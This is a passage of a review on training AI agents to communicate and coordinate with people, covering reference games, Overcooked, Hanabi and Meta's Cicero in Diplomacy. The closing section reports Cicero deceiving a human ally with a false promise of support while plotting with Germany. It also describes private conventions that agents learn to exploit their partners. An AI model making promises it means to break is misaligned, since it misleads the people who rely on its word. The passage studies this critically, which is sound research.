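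At each turn, the speaker writes four possible descriptions of the target, and the listener makes a guess from each one. Let V be the set of four attempts, u(t) the description in attempt t and |u(t)| its length in words. The training procedure first finds the shortest description that worked:

$$t^*=\arg\min_{t\in V,\ t\text{ succeeds}}|u(t)|.$$

It then pairs t* with every other attempt that failed or used more words, and marks t* as the better of the two. Suppose the target is a photograph of a man flying a kite, and the four attempts are:

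| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| the man in the black wetsuit flying a red kite | 10 | right |
| man in wetsuit | 3 | right |
| a person with a kite on the sand | 8 | wrong |
| kite | 1 | wrong |

"Man in wetsuit" is the shortest description that worked, so it wins against each of the other three, including "kite", which is shorter but failed. If all four had failed, this turn would have produced no pairs.

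One of the four attempts, chosen at random, is then added to the game's history before the next picture. After 500 games with photographs, the researchers trained the speaker to make the better description in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, with a KL term to keep the speaker close to the original model.

Descriptions get shorter during the game because the listener can use the history, even though no pair compares a description with what the speaker wrote earlier. The first time a picture comes up, a short description will often fail, so a longer one wins. By the third or fourth time, the listener has seen a full description of the picture along with the right answer, so two or three words may be enough. The speaker therefore learns to give detail at first and drop it later.

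The listener didn't change while the speaker learned. Vaduguru and colleagues had trained it beforehand on 250 artificial games made from photograph captions. People had written those captions without seeing the other pictures in the game. So the listener had learned how people describe photographs, even though the researchers used no human examples of shortening.

### Results with human listeners

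The researchers then tested the speaker with people, who played 63 games with it using photographs and 60 using tangrams. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In one game with several kite photographs, the speaker stopped mentioning kites, a detail that didn't help to tell the pictures apart.

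Each person also played a game with another speaker for comparison. By the last round, people responded faster to the speaker trained for success and brevity than to the others. In the games with photographs, though, they didn't clearly prefer that speaker when asked.

To test whether the speaker needed both parts of the rule, Vaduguru and colleagues trained one speaker only to succeed and another only to be brief. The speaker trained only to succeed was more accurate with people than the one trained on both, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over a game. The speaker trained only to be brief wrote short messages, and GPT-5-mini, as the listener in games with photographs, did little better than guessing from them. The researchers didn't test this speaker with people.

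In games with photographs, 21 of the 30 human speakers settled on consistent descriptions, while the other nine kept introducing new words. Listeners took longer to respond to those nine, so the trained speaker was more like the people who were easier to understand.

### Learning the habit from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, taught the same habit using human text. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where someone describes a thing at length and later refers to it more briefly. From these they made about 11,000 pairs in which the short later mention was better than a repeat of the long one.

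A model trained only on these pairs might learn to be brief from the start, before its partner knew what it meant. The researchers therefore added about 10,000 pairs in which the full description was better at first mention. They also taught the model to write a special marker before anything it was mentioning again.

The researchers tested the models on a word game the models hadn't been trained on. The speaker describes one of four everyday objects without using its name, and each object comes up six times. Over a game, the trained Gemma model shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 to 31 characters, and the trained Llama model by 14%. The original models often made theirs longer. Human speakers got down to 17 characters, but that figure excludes about a third of them, who had apparently thought they were supposed to change their descriptions each time.

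The 26% and the 41% come from different games, so we can't use them to judge which method works better. The listener in the word game was also GPT-4o-mini, so Hua and colleagues showed that human text can teach a model to shorten its messages, but not that people find the messages easy to follow. Their method does prevent the speaker from learning to exploit a training partner, because the speaker learns from scripts instead.

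Wright and Suhr found that a model may need very few human examples to learn to write briefly. They trained Molmo, an image and text model, on about 88 descriptions that people had written for other people. With Qwen, another such model, as the listener, Molmo succeeded 60.3% of the time using 3.3 words. The speaker they had trained for success with a frozen listener reached 61.9% but used 19.7 words. Training the first speaker further to imitate human gaze made it worse. The 88 descriptions came from the same kind of task as the test, which gave them an advantage over television scripts.

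### Why did the trained speaker work with people?

Vaduguru and colleagues' method combined a pretrained speaker, a frozen listener, comparisons between messages written for the same turn, and a length penalty. Their experiments isolate the effects of the length penalty and the requirement to succeed. The penalty made messages short, but people understood the speaker trained without it even more often, so it can't be why the training carried over to people. It does address a problem with the bargaining models, whose messages grew so long that people stopped reading them. Wright and Suhr got a similar result with single descriptions, where a per-word penalty cut the length from 19.7 to 9.5 words and Qwen's success fell by less than one percentage point.

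A pretrained speaker is probably necessary, since people could not understand the code that Lazaridou and colleagues' agents invented from scratch. But it isn't enough. In the tangram games of Jones and colleagues, pairs of GPT-5 models reached 99% accuracy by the fourth round and pairs of people reached 93% by the fifth, but mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 reached only about 70%. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry. Instructions to write short, humanlike descriptions shortened GPT-5's messages to human length and slightly improved its accuracy with people, but mixed pairs still did much worse than pairs of people.

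GPT-5 had no special training with a copy of itself for this game, so a code learned that way didn't cause the mixed pairs to fail. Even without such training, two copies of a model tend to describe and interpret a figure alike. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by comparing real pairs of GPT-5 models with artificial pairs, made by combining turns from separate games about the same figure. The models shared words just as often in the artificial pairs as in the real ones, while people shared far more words in real pairs.

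These mixed pairs also had a harder task than the people in Vaduguru and colleagues' study, because they had to tell apart ten figures instead of four and the model had to understand people as well as describe things to them. Models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with language. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 described a sequence of baskets to people, whose accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. Accuracy fell partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order.

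Freezing the listener helped some of Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers a little and didn't help others. Vaduguru and colleagues never trained their speaker with a listener that was still learning, so we don't know what freezing the listener contributed. They also didn't test whether comparing messages works better than an ordinary numerical reward. Comparing messages for the same turn keeps the speaker from getting credit for having an easy picture to describe, but the speaker could still learn a phrase that only the listener understands.

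The speaker wrote all the descriptions before this training, and the researchers trained it on them only once. This may have mattered as much. As with the filtered bargaining games, the training could favor a strange phrase only if the model already wrote it, but here the speaker had no later games in which to build on it. Reranking is similar, since the reward there also chooses among sentences that a pretrained model has written.

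The KL term may have helped too, although Vaduguru and colleagues didn't try training without it. When Wright and Suhr removed the KL penalty from one of their speakers, its reward rose late in training, but its messages shrank to one or two tokens and it did worse in tests with a different listener.

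## Overcooked and Hanabi: human models and varied partners

In the picture games, a speaker's success with people depended on its language model, its reward and its listener. The choice of training partner is easier to study by itself in games with little or no free speech. Players of Overcooked can't send messages, and players of Hanabi can give only a few kinds of hint.

### Training with a model of a person

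Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both players receive 20 points for each soup. The five kitchens call for different kinds of coordination:

| Kitchen | What the cooks have to do |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Keep out of each other's way in a small space |
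| Asymmetric Advantages | Divide the work so that each does what is quickest from their side |
| Coordination Ring | Move round a narrow loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Work together on every soup, because neither can make and serve one alone |
| Counter Circuit | Notice that passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round |

The researchers recorded about 16 games per kitchen, each played by a pair of online workers. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate model to imitate the players in each half. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person in tests.

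They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained together in a population of three, and agents trained with the human model. In most kitchens, this last group had to start with self-play, because otherwise the agents tended to let the human model do the cooking and never learned to play well.

The self-play and population agents did very well with the partners they had trained with. With the test model, they struggled to match a program that imitated people, while the agent trained with the human model clearly did better than both. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, but people used both. While a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to deliver soup from the top one. The agent trained with the human model used either pot, depending on the situation.

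Sixty online workers then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play), and in some kitchens people scored higher with it than with another person. But Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, some because they were broken and others because people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

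People probably narrowed the gap by adapting. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually kept going around in one direction and repeatedly bumped into the other player. Unlike the imitation model, a person could learn to step aside.

A human model can also hurt an agent's performance if the agent relies on it too heavily. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that worked out its best moves from a model of its partner. It did well when the model was exactly right, but when they gave it the model built from the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in a loop and delivered little or nothing. Both players always chose their most likely move in this test, which made loops more likely.

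### Fictitious Co-Play

The imitation model was less predictable than a trained agent, so practice with it may have helped because the practice was varied, whether or not the model resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because their population agents had the same problems as the self-play agents. But three agents that learn together may all end up playing the same way.

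Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a much more varied population. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. They can settle on different conventions, such as which way to go round a loop.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, about half as good as it will become, and fully trained. The earlier versions stand in for less skilled players.
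3. Freeze all 96 versions.
4. Train a new agent by drawing a partner from this pool for each game. None of the partners can learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The saved versions require no extra training, because the agents pass through those stages anyway. They also made the biggest difference. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners the agent hadn't trained with. In two of the variants, the partners' neural networks also differed in design.

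| Test partner | Full method | Fully trained partners only | Full method, varied networks | Fully trained partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When paired with the model of a person, an agent that had practised with three versions each of just four agents delivered 8.4 soups, far more than one that had practised with 32 experts. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 made little further difference.

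Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents, for 10 cents a soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model (p < 0.001). People also preferred it as a partner, though its lead over the human-model agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the participant, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved".

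### Is human data unnecessary?

Strouse and colleagues compared an agent trained with 96 machine partners to the human-model agent, which trained with one imitation of a few people. They recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of this data to build the imitation. They cite earlier work in which agents trained with several human models coped better with unfamiliar partners, and suggest combining the two approaches.

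The researchers also used some human data. The model of a person in the table came from the other half of the recordings, and they used such tests to choose which agents to try with people. The Fictitious Co-Play agent never trained on this data, but it may have helped the researchers choose a good version of the method.

The partners in the pool differ in their random starts and stages of learning. In a small kitchen, this variety covers much of what a stranger might do, since there are only two ways round a loop and two pots to choose from. The pool is less likely to cover people who have a goal other than making as much soup as possible. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task, and that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

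A population trained from scratch also can't teach an agent English. Suppose the cooks could send each other one of ten words, including "onion" and "dish", and were rewarded only for delivering soup. A pair that swapped the meanings of "onion" and "dish" would deliver just as many soups.

As in the signalling game, the reward doesn't favour one set of meanings, and adding more training partners can't change that. Even if the pool contained a partner for every possible code, only one in 3.6 million would use all ten words as an English speaker does. The agent might learn to work out each partner's code during a game, but it still wouldn't know what a person meant the first time they said "onion". Training partners built from pretrained language models already share English with people, but they may still need data from real users to behave like them. Fine-tuned user simulators are meant to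 provide that likeness.

### True hints with private meanings

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours, with cards numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build a pile of each colour in ascending order and score a point for each card, up to 25. On their turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends a token on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The pair starts with eight hint tokens and can regain spent tokens by discarding. The game ends early after three wrong plays.

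In Hanabi, people read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner uses a scarce hint token to point at a single card, that card is probably worth playing. Trained agents can develop much stranger conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

Suppose that in Hanabi your oldest card is a red 4, your newest is a blue 1, and both piles are empty. Your partner points out the red card. An agent trained with your partner would play the blue 1 and score a point, but you might wrongly play the red 4. The hint was true, as in the "Mike has a hat" example, because the rules don't allow false hints, but you had no way to know that it meant you should play the blue 1.

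### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on choices like "red rather than blue". Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi doesn't change the rules or the score. During training, Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player. One agent's red may be the other's blue, so a rule that red means "play your newest card" no longer works reliably.

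If J(π¹, π²) is the average score of two players' strategies, ordinary self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-Play maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[J(\pi^1,\varphi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. For the colours in Hanabi, there are 5! = 120 of these. In the lever game, a player who picks one of the nine identical levers now matches a relabelled partner only one time in nine, so Other-Play chooses the lever worth 0.9.

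Other-Play can remove only arbitrary choices between things that are interchangeable, and researchers have to identify these in advance. Some Other-Play agents use any colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card. Shuffling the colours can't break this convention, because a colour hint is still a colour hint after the shuffle. A person would need many games to work out what the hint meant.

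The table gives scores from earlier tests of Other-Play and of a self-play agent that also practised predicting which cards were playable.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The agents' scores differed by only 1.4 points in cross-play but by 6.6 points with people, so the self-play agent's good cross-play score poorly predicted how well it would do with people. The human test was small. It used only two deals, and each person played one game with each agent.

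### When people dislike a partner that scores well

Other-Play's results with people were good for a learned agent, but they did not show how it compared with a program with hand-written rules. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared it with SmartBot, a rule-based program that follows common human conventions. In the study, 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

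People's scores with the two agents were not significantly different (p = 0.71), but they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better player. They disagreed only about which agent took more mental effort, and some who found Other-Play less effort had given up on working with it. After the agent ignored several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

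Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, but all three gave SmartBot the highest possible preference rating. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, perhaps because its moves made their knowledge of the game less useful. Other-Play prepares an agent for partners trained the same way, whereas human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards.

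Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the test with 241 people and eight agents. When they excluded an agent that moved at random, team score correlated with people's ratings of the teamwork at 0.20, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. How well an agent played with agents of other designs didn't significantly predict its rating.

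People disliked moves that looked senseless. Participants could click a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they clicked it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card was unplayable. Other-Play made this mistake relatively often.

In this larger study, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues consider this consistent with their earlier result, but the two results seem to disagree. The 2021 participants were mostly experienced players, and the novices among them also rated the two agents similarly, so the results might differ because the larger study's participants were less experienced.

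Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, which builds conventions up in stages. The first agent learns to take hints only literally. The second learns to play assuming its partner behaves like the first, and so on. Each stage starts from something every player can derive from the rules, which leaves less room for arbitrary codes. At the fourth stage, agents averaged 24.2 points with copies of themselves and 23.9 with separately trained agents of the same kind.

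Because scores and ratings disagree, researchers have measured both. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, partly from Hanabi games that 94 people played with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned one.

### Testing agents with models of Hanabi players

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built models of human players that anyone can test an agent against. They trained the two-player models to imitate 101,096 games from a Hanabi website, then improved them by self-play, with a KL penalty to keep them close to human play. Before self-play, the models scored zero in 11% to 18% of games played with copies of themselves, because three mistakes reduce the score to zero in this version of Hanabi. After self-play,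 that fell to at most 0.1%, and the models still predicted people's moves nearly as well.

The researchers keep these models private and have released only a small part of the data, including 1,858 two-player games. This forces entrants to make good use of limited human data and makes it harder for them to fit their agents to the test. Average scores in the two-player game were:

| How the agent learned | Human games available | Score |
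|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 |
| Training with a human model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a KL penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Training with a human model | 101,096 | 22.59 |

In Hanabi, the agent trained with a human model beat Fictitious Co-Play by more than five points, the reverse of the result in Overcooked. The human model was trained on far more data than the one in Overcooked, and varied self-play partners may be less useful in a game that depends on what hints mean. The researchers also trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, so another training run might have done better.

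Off-belief learning did best among the agents without access to the full data, which shows that human data isn't always necessary, even when messages matter. But the rules of Hanabi guarantee each hint's literal meaning, so an agent can work out sensible uses from that meaning. An agent doing a task in English doesn't have that starting point, because the task's rules don't define words like "onion".

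Using all the data raised the human-model approach's score by about three points. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the test, because the test partners were models built from the same games. Everyone on the website also follows a published set of conventions, so we can infer little from these scores about how the agents would do with beginners.

Dizdarević and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 with basic instructions and 9.91 when they added a description of the website's conventions. Each average comes from only 100 games, and much stronger language models have since appeared. Still, the improvement shows that a written explanation of the conventions can replace some of the practice.

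### Human data and a range of skills

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combined a human model with varied partners and tested the result with people. They began with a known weakness of training with a human model, which has no human examples to guide its response when the agent tries a move that people never make. The agent may learn to exploit that response and then confuse real players, who may quit.

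Their method has three parts. They first improved their imitation model by having it look ahead during play, using different limits on how far it could depart from human moves. This produced partners that ranged from average to exceptional players, much as the saved versions in Fictitious Co-Play covered different levels of skill. They then trained an agent with these partners, choosing each move a to maximise

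$$Q(a)+\lambda\log\pi_{BC}(a),$$

where Q is the expected score after the move and π_BC is the probability that the original imitation model gives it. Finally, the agent looks ahead during real games to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose an odd move has an expected score of 20.1 and a probability of 1% under the human model, while an ordinary move has an expected score of 20.0 and a probability of 60%. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 19.64 and 19.95, so the agent makes the ordinary move. If the odd move had an expected score of 21, its total would be 20.54 and the agent would choose it. The agent therefore gives up small gains that might depend on a flaw in the human model, but keeps large ones.

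The agent outscored human experts when each played with strangers of varied skill, without practice or discussion beforehand. Experts who played repeatedly with both this agent and one trained in the ordinary way with an imitation model also scored higher with this agent. Results with real players are stronger evidence than scores with models of people, because real players can be confused in ways the models don't reproduce.

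### Growing a population that uses English

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021), brought varied partners back to the picture game. Their speaker describes a photograph in English, and a listener has to pick it out of ten. They had 5,000 photographs with descriptions written by people. Earlier researchers had trained fixed populations of agents, but the agents tended to adapt to one another until they all used the same conventions. Gupta and colleagues therefore kept adding new agents:

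1. Train a speaker and a listener to imitate the human descriptions.
2. Add copies of both to a growing pool of past agents.
3. Train a general listener with all the speakers in the pool, and a general speaker with all the listeners.
4. Let the newest speaker practise for reward with the general listener, and the newest listener with the general speaker.
5. Give the newest pair more practice on the human descriptions, then return to step 2.

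Meta-learning prepares the general agents to adjust quickly to a partner. For each partner, the training procedure makes a trial update to the agent based on some games and tests the updated agent on others. It then adjusts the agent's starting point so that such updates work better. Both general agents finish with a round of training on the human descriptions.

The pool became more varied as it grew, with a widening gap between the speakers that the general listener understood best and worst. Speakers and listeners paired across five separate runs did almost as well as with the partners they had trained with. Agents from a method with a fixed population did much worse with some partners they had not trained with.

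The general speaker's descriptions were also more like a person's, scoring 29.3 on BLEU, compared with 24.2 for a speaker trained only to imitate the same 5,000 descriptions. Seeded iterated learning scored 25.6, and alternating between imitation and self-play with a single pair scored 26.1. Training a fixed number of agents and occasionally replacing some with fresh copies of the imitation agent scored 28.4. Most of the improvement over a single pair may therefore have come from having several partners and occasionally bringing back agents that wrote like people, with a smaller contribution from the growing pool and meta-learning.

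In games with people, the new agents did better than all these alternatives, as speakers and as listeners, and came closest to the success rate of human pairs. Participants never played consecutive games with the same agent, so they couldn't get used to an agent's private code, such as always calling cats "onions".

The researchers didn't test a growing population without human descriptions, but its agents would have had no reason to use English as people do. They tried replacing the separate practice on human descriptions with a penalty for moving away from the imitation agent, and this worked nearly as well. Having some human data seems to have mattered more than how they used it, at least in a game where each person sent or read a single description and couldn't ask questions or object.

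## Cicero: negotiating with people in Diplomacy

People who played the picture games had no reason to doubt a description, because both players wanted the same result. In the board game Diplomacy, players need each other's help but often gain by lying. In 2022, Meta secretly entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it negotiated with people in English and outscored most of them.

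### A game of alliances

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All units are equally strong, so a single army can't force its way into a defended province. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which may belong to another player. Before each round of moves, the players talk privately in pairs. Then they all reveal their orders at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

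If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of all the squares to get that player's score. Suppose five players survive with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres. The squares add up to 250, so the leader scores 100/250, or 40%, and the runner-up 64/250, or about 26%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum. But optimal play is guaranteed to protect a player from any opponent only in two-player zero-sum games. With seven players, two can both gain at the expense of the other five, and a player whom nobody wants as an ally can lose despite excellent tactics. A program that practises only with copies of itself learns what those copies treat as friendly or threatening, and people may see the same moves differently.

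### Planning that stays close to human play

Meta's researchers first studied this problem in a version of the game in which players can communicate only through their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and each of four programs played 50 games. The researchers also tested these and other programs against a mixed group of programs.

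| Program | How it learned | Score with other programs | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, held closer to human play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, held less closely to human play | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Practice against a model that imitates people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Self-play, starting from a model that imitates people | 15% | not tested |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

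DORA used a method that had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in games with six people it scored slightly less than an equal share. DNVI started from human play, but this helped little because it moved away from human play during training. The two Diplodocus programs were penalized for moving away from human play throughout training. In the human tournament, their lead over DORA was too large to attribute to chance, but their lead over BRBot was not. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and each most wanted to cooperate with a Diplodocus program.

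Diplodocus and Cicero also use this penalty when they plan a move, which is called human-regularised planning. The planner models each player as wanting a high score but also tending to play as people usually do in that position. It therefore multiplies an imitation model's probability for each set of orders by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the expected score from those orders and λ has the same role as β in the KL penalty.

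Suppose England has agreed to a truce, and the imitation model expects people in England's position to retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. Attacking would raise England's expected score by two percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the planner puts the chance of an attack at 23%, close to the human figure. With λ = 0.01, it puts it at 65%. (In a real game, the planner repeats the calculation many times, because each player's best orders depend on everyone else's.)

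Cicero's imitation model also reads the conversation, so messages can change the plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own. If England says it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees and also asks France to empty two provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but refuses to leave the provinces open.

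### From a plan to a message

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 12.9 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 online games. The researchers labelled each message with the orders that the sender and receiver seemed likely to give if the conversation ended there. They inferred these orders with a model trained on situations in which players didn't appear to be lying. The labels taught the language model to write messages that fit a given plan for the sender and receiver.

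In one example, Cicero plays Austria and has asked Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero then produces its reply as follows:

1. The imitation model reads Italy's request and updates its predictions.
2. The planner chooses Austria's orders. Its army in Vienna will move to Bohemia, and its unit in Serbia will support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.
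3. From the orders Italy is reasonably likely to give, the planner picks the ones that would help Austria most. Here, Italy's unit in Tyrolia supports the move to Bohemia.
4. The language model receives both sets of orders, the board and the conversation, and writes several possible replies.
5. Filters remove bad replies. One group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense, such as a mention of a unit that doesn't exist. Another filter looks for conflicts with the planned orders, and a third removes messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one that warns a player of an attack.
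6. Cicero sends a reply that passes. In this case, it agrees and says that it has ordered Serbia to support the move to Bulgaria.

Conditioning on the plan improved Cicero's messages. Experts rated unfiltered messages from 126 situations and found 93% of Cicero's consistent with its plan, compared with 83% from a model that saw the board but not the plan. The filters were less reliable, and the one that looked for conflicts with the plan caught 65% of them in a test.

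Reinforcement learning trained the planner but not the language model, so the two players in a conversation couldn't develop a private code by practising together. Simulating conversations during self-play would also have required too much computation. This design resembles the earlier bargaining systems that separated choosing a move from wording it, and the last filter works like reranking in the picture game.

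### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games in the league between August and October 2022, against 82 different people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in all. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

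The website told its users that some game modes included AI players, but the researchers didn't tell Cicero's opponents that they were facing one. Nobody voiced a suspicion during a game, but one player did afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped Cicero pass as human, because people in a hurry also make odd mistakes.

People evidently understood Cicero well enough to play a normal game with it. But we can't tell from the league how much its messages contributed to its score, because the researchers didn't enter a version that planned equally well but talked badly or not at all. Diplodocus, which sent no messages, had averaged about 27% with people. The two agents played with different people under different rules, but their scores suggest that good planning may account for much of Cicero's success.

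### Did Cicero win by cooperating?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its communication. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either Cicero's ordinary ones, only those about moves, or random ones from old games. The best kind of message gained a copy just 0.2 supply centres over random messages, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia. Chance could easily explain the 0.2 difference.

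This is good evidence that copies of Cicero don't need to talk to each other. It is weaker evidence about games with people, because the copies share a planner and can predict each other's moves without messages. A person who gets no reply, or a meaningless one, may look for another ally.

The researchers then ran 24 games with people, who knew that some of the players were programs. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. Cicero won 20 of the games, though its copies filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally skilled. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 and people averaged 1.0.

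To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before the talking began and recorded Cicero's plans at the same point. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the receiver carried it out and hadn't already planned to. A commitment counted as broken if a player agreed to a move in a message and then didn't make it. A program searched the messages for both.

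| Sender and receiver | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as likely to follow another person's suggestion as Cicero's. Cicero may have made poorer suggestions, but people may also have discounted good ones because of their source, since most could tell by the end of a game which players were programs. Cicero also tends to ask for orders its partner is already likely to give. A suggestion that matches the partner's plan doesn't count as persuasion, so Cicero looks unpersuasive even when it is coordinating well.

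The survey answers are harder to explain away. Of 42 responses, 52% disagreed that the player had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for plans with other players. Only 17% agreed that the AIs communicated transparently, compared with 45% for people.

Cicero appeared to break its commitments less often than people did, but that result is uncertain. When experts checked the messages that a program had flagged as broken commitments, only about half really were. The program also missed any deception that didn't involve a specific move, such as a false offer of a long-term alliance.

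People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor judges, since the senders had marked only five of the 162 messages they suspected from other people as lies. They also reported lying to Cicero more often, in about 5.3% of their messages, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected a program not to hold a grudge. If so, knowing that a partner is a program can make cooperation worse, however well it writes.

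### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". On its website, Meta AI also presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the records of Cicero's games and reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Deception* (2023), which was published in the journal Patterns in 2024.

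Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, where England was vulnerable, and Germany agreed. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to support it there. After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's wording, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

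Mike Lewis, who worked on both Cicero and the 2017 bargaining agents, had said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally, although it sometimes changed its mind. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain this case, because Cicero approached England only after planning the attack with Germany. A forum post, *We need to talk about Cicero*, points out that a change of mind is technically possible. Cicero makes a new plan after every message, so it could have planned to support England when it made the promise and dropped the plan a moment later. The post still calls this defence absurd, since England was misled either way.

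A third possibility is that the promise contradicted Cicero's plan at the time and the filter missed it, as it missed about a third of such conflicts in testing. We can't tell from the messages alone which of these happened. The result for England is the same in each case, but a better filter would only catch promises that conflict with the current plan. It wouldn't stop Cicero from making a promise that matches its plan and breaking it after the plan changes.

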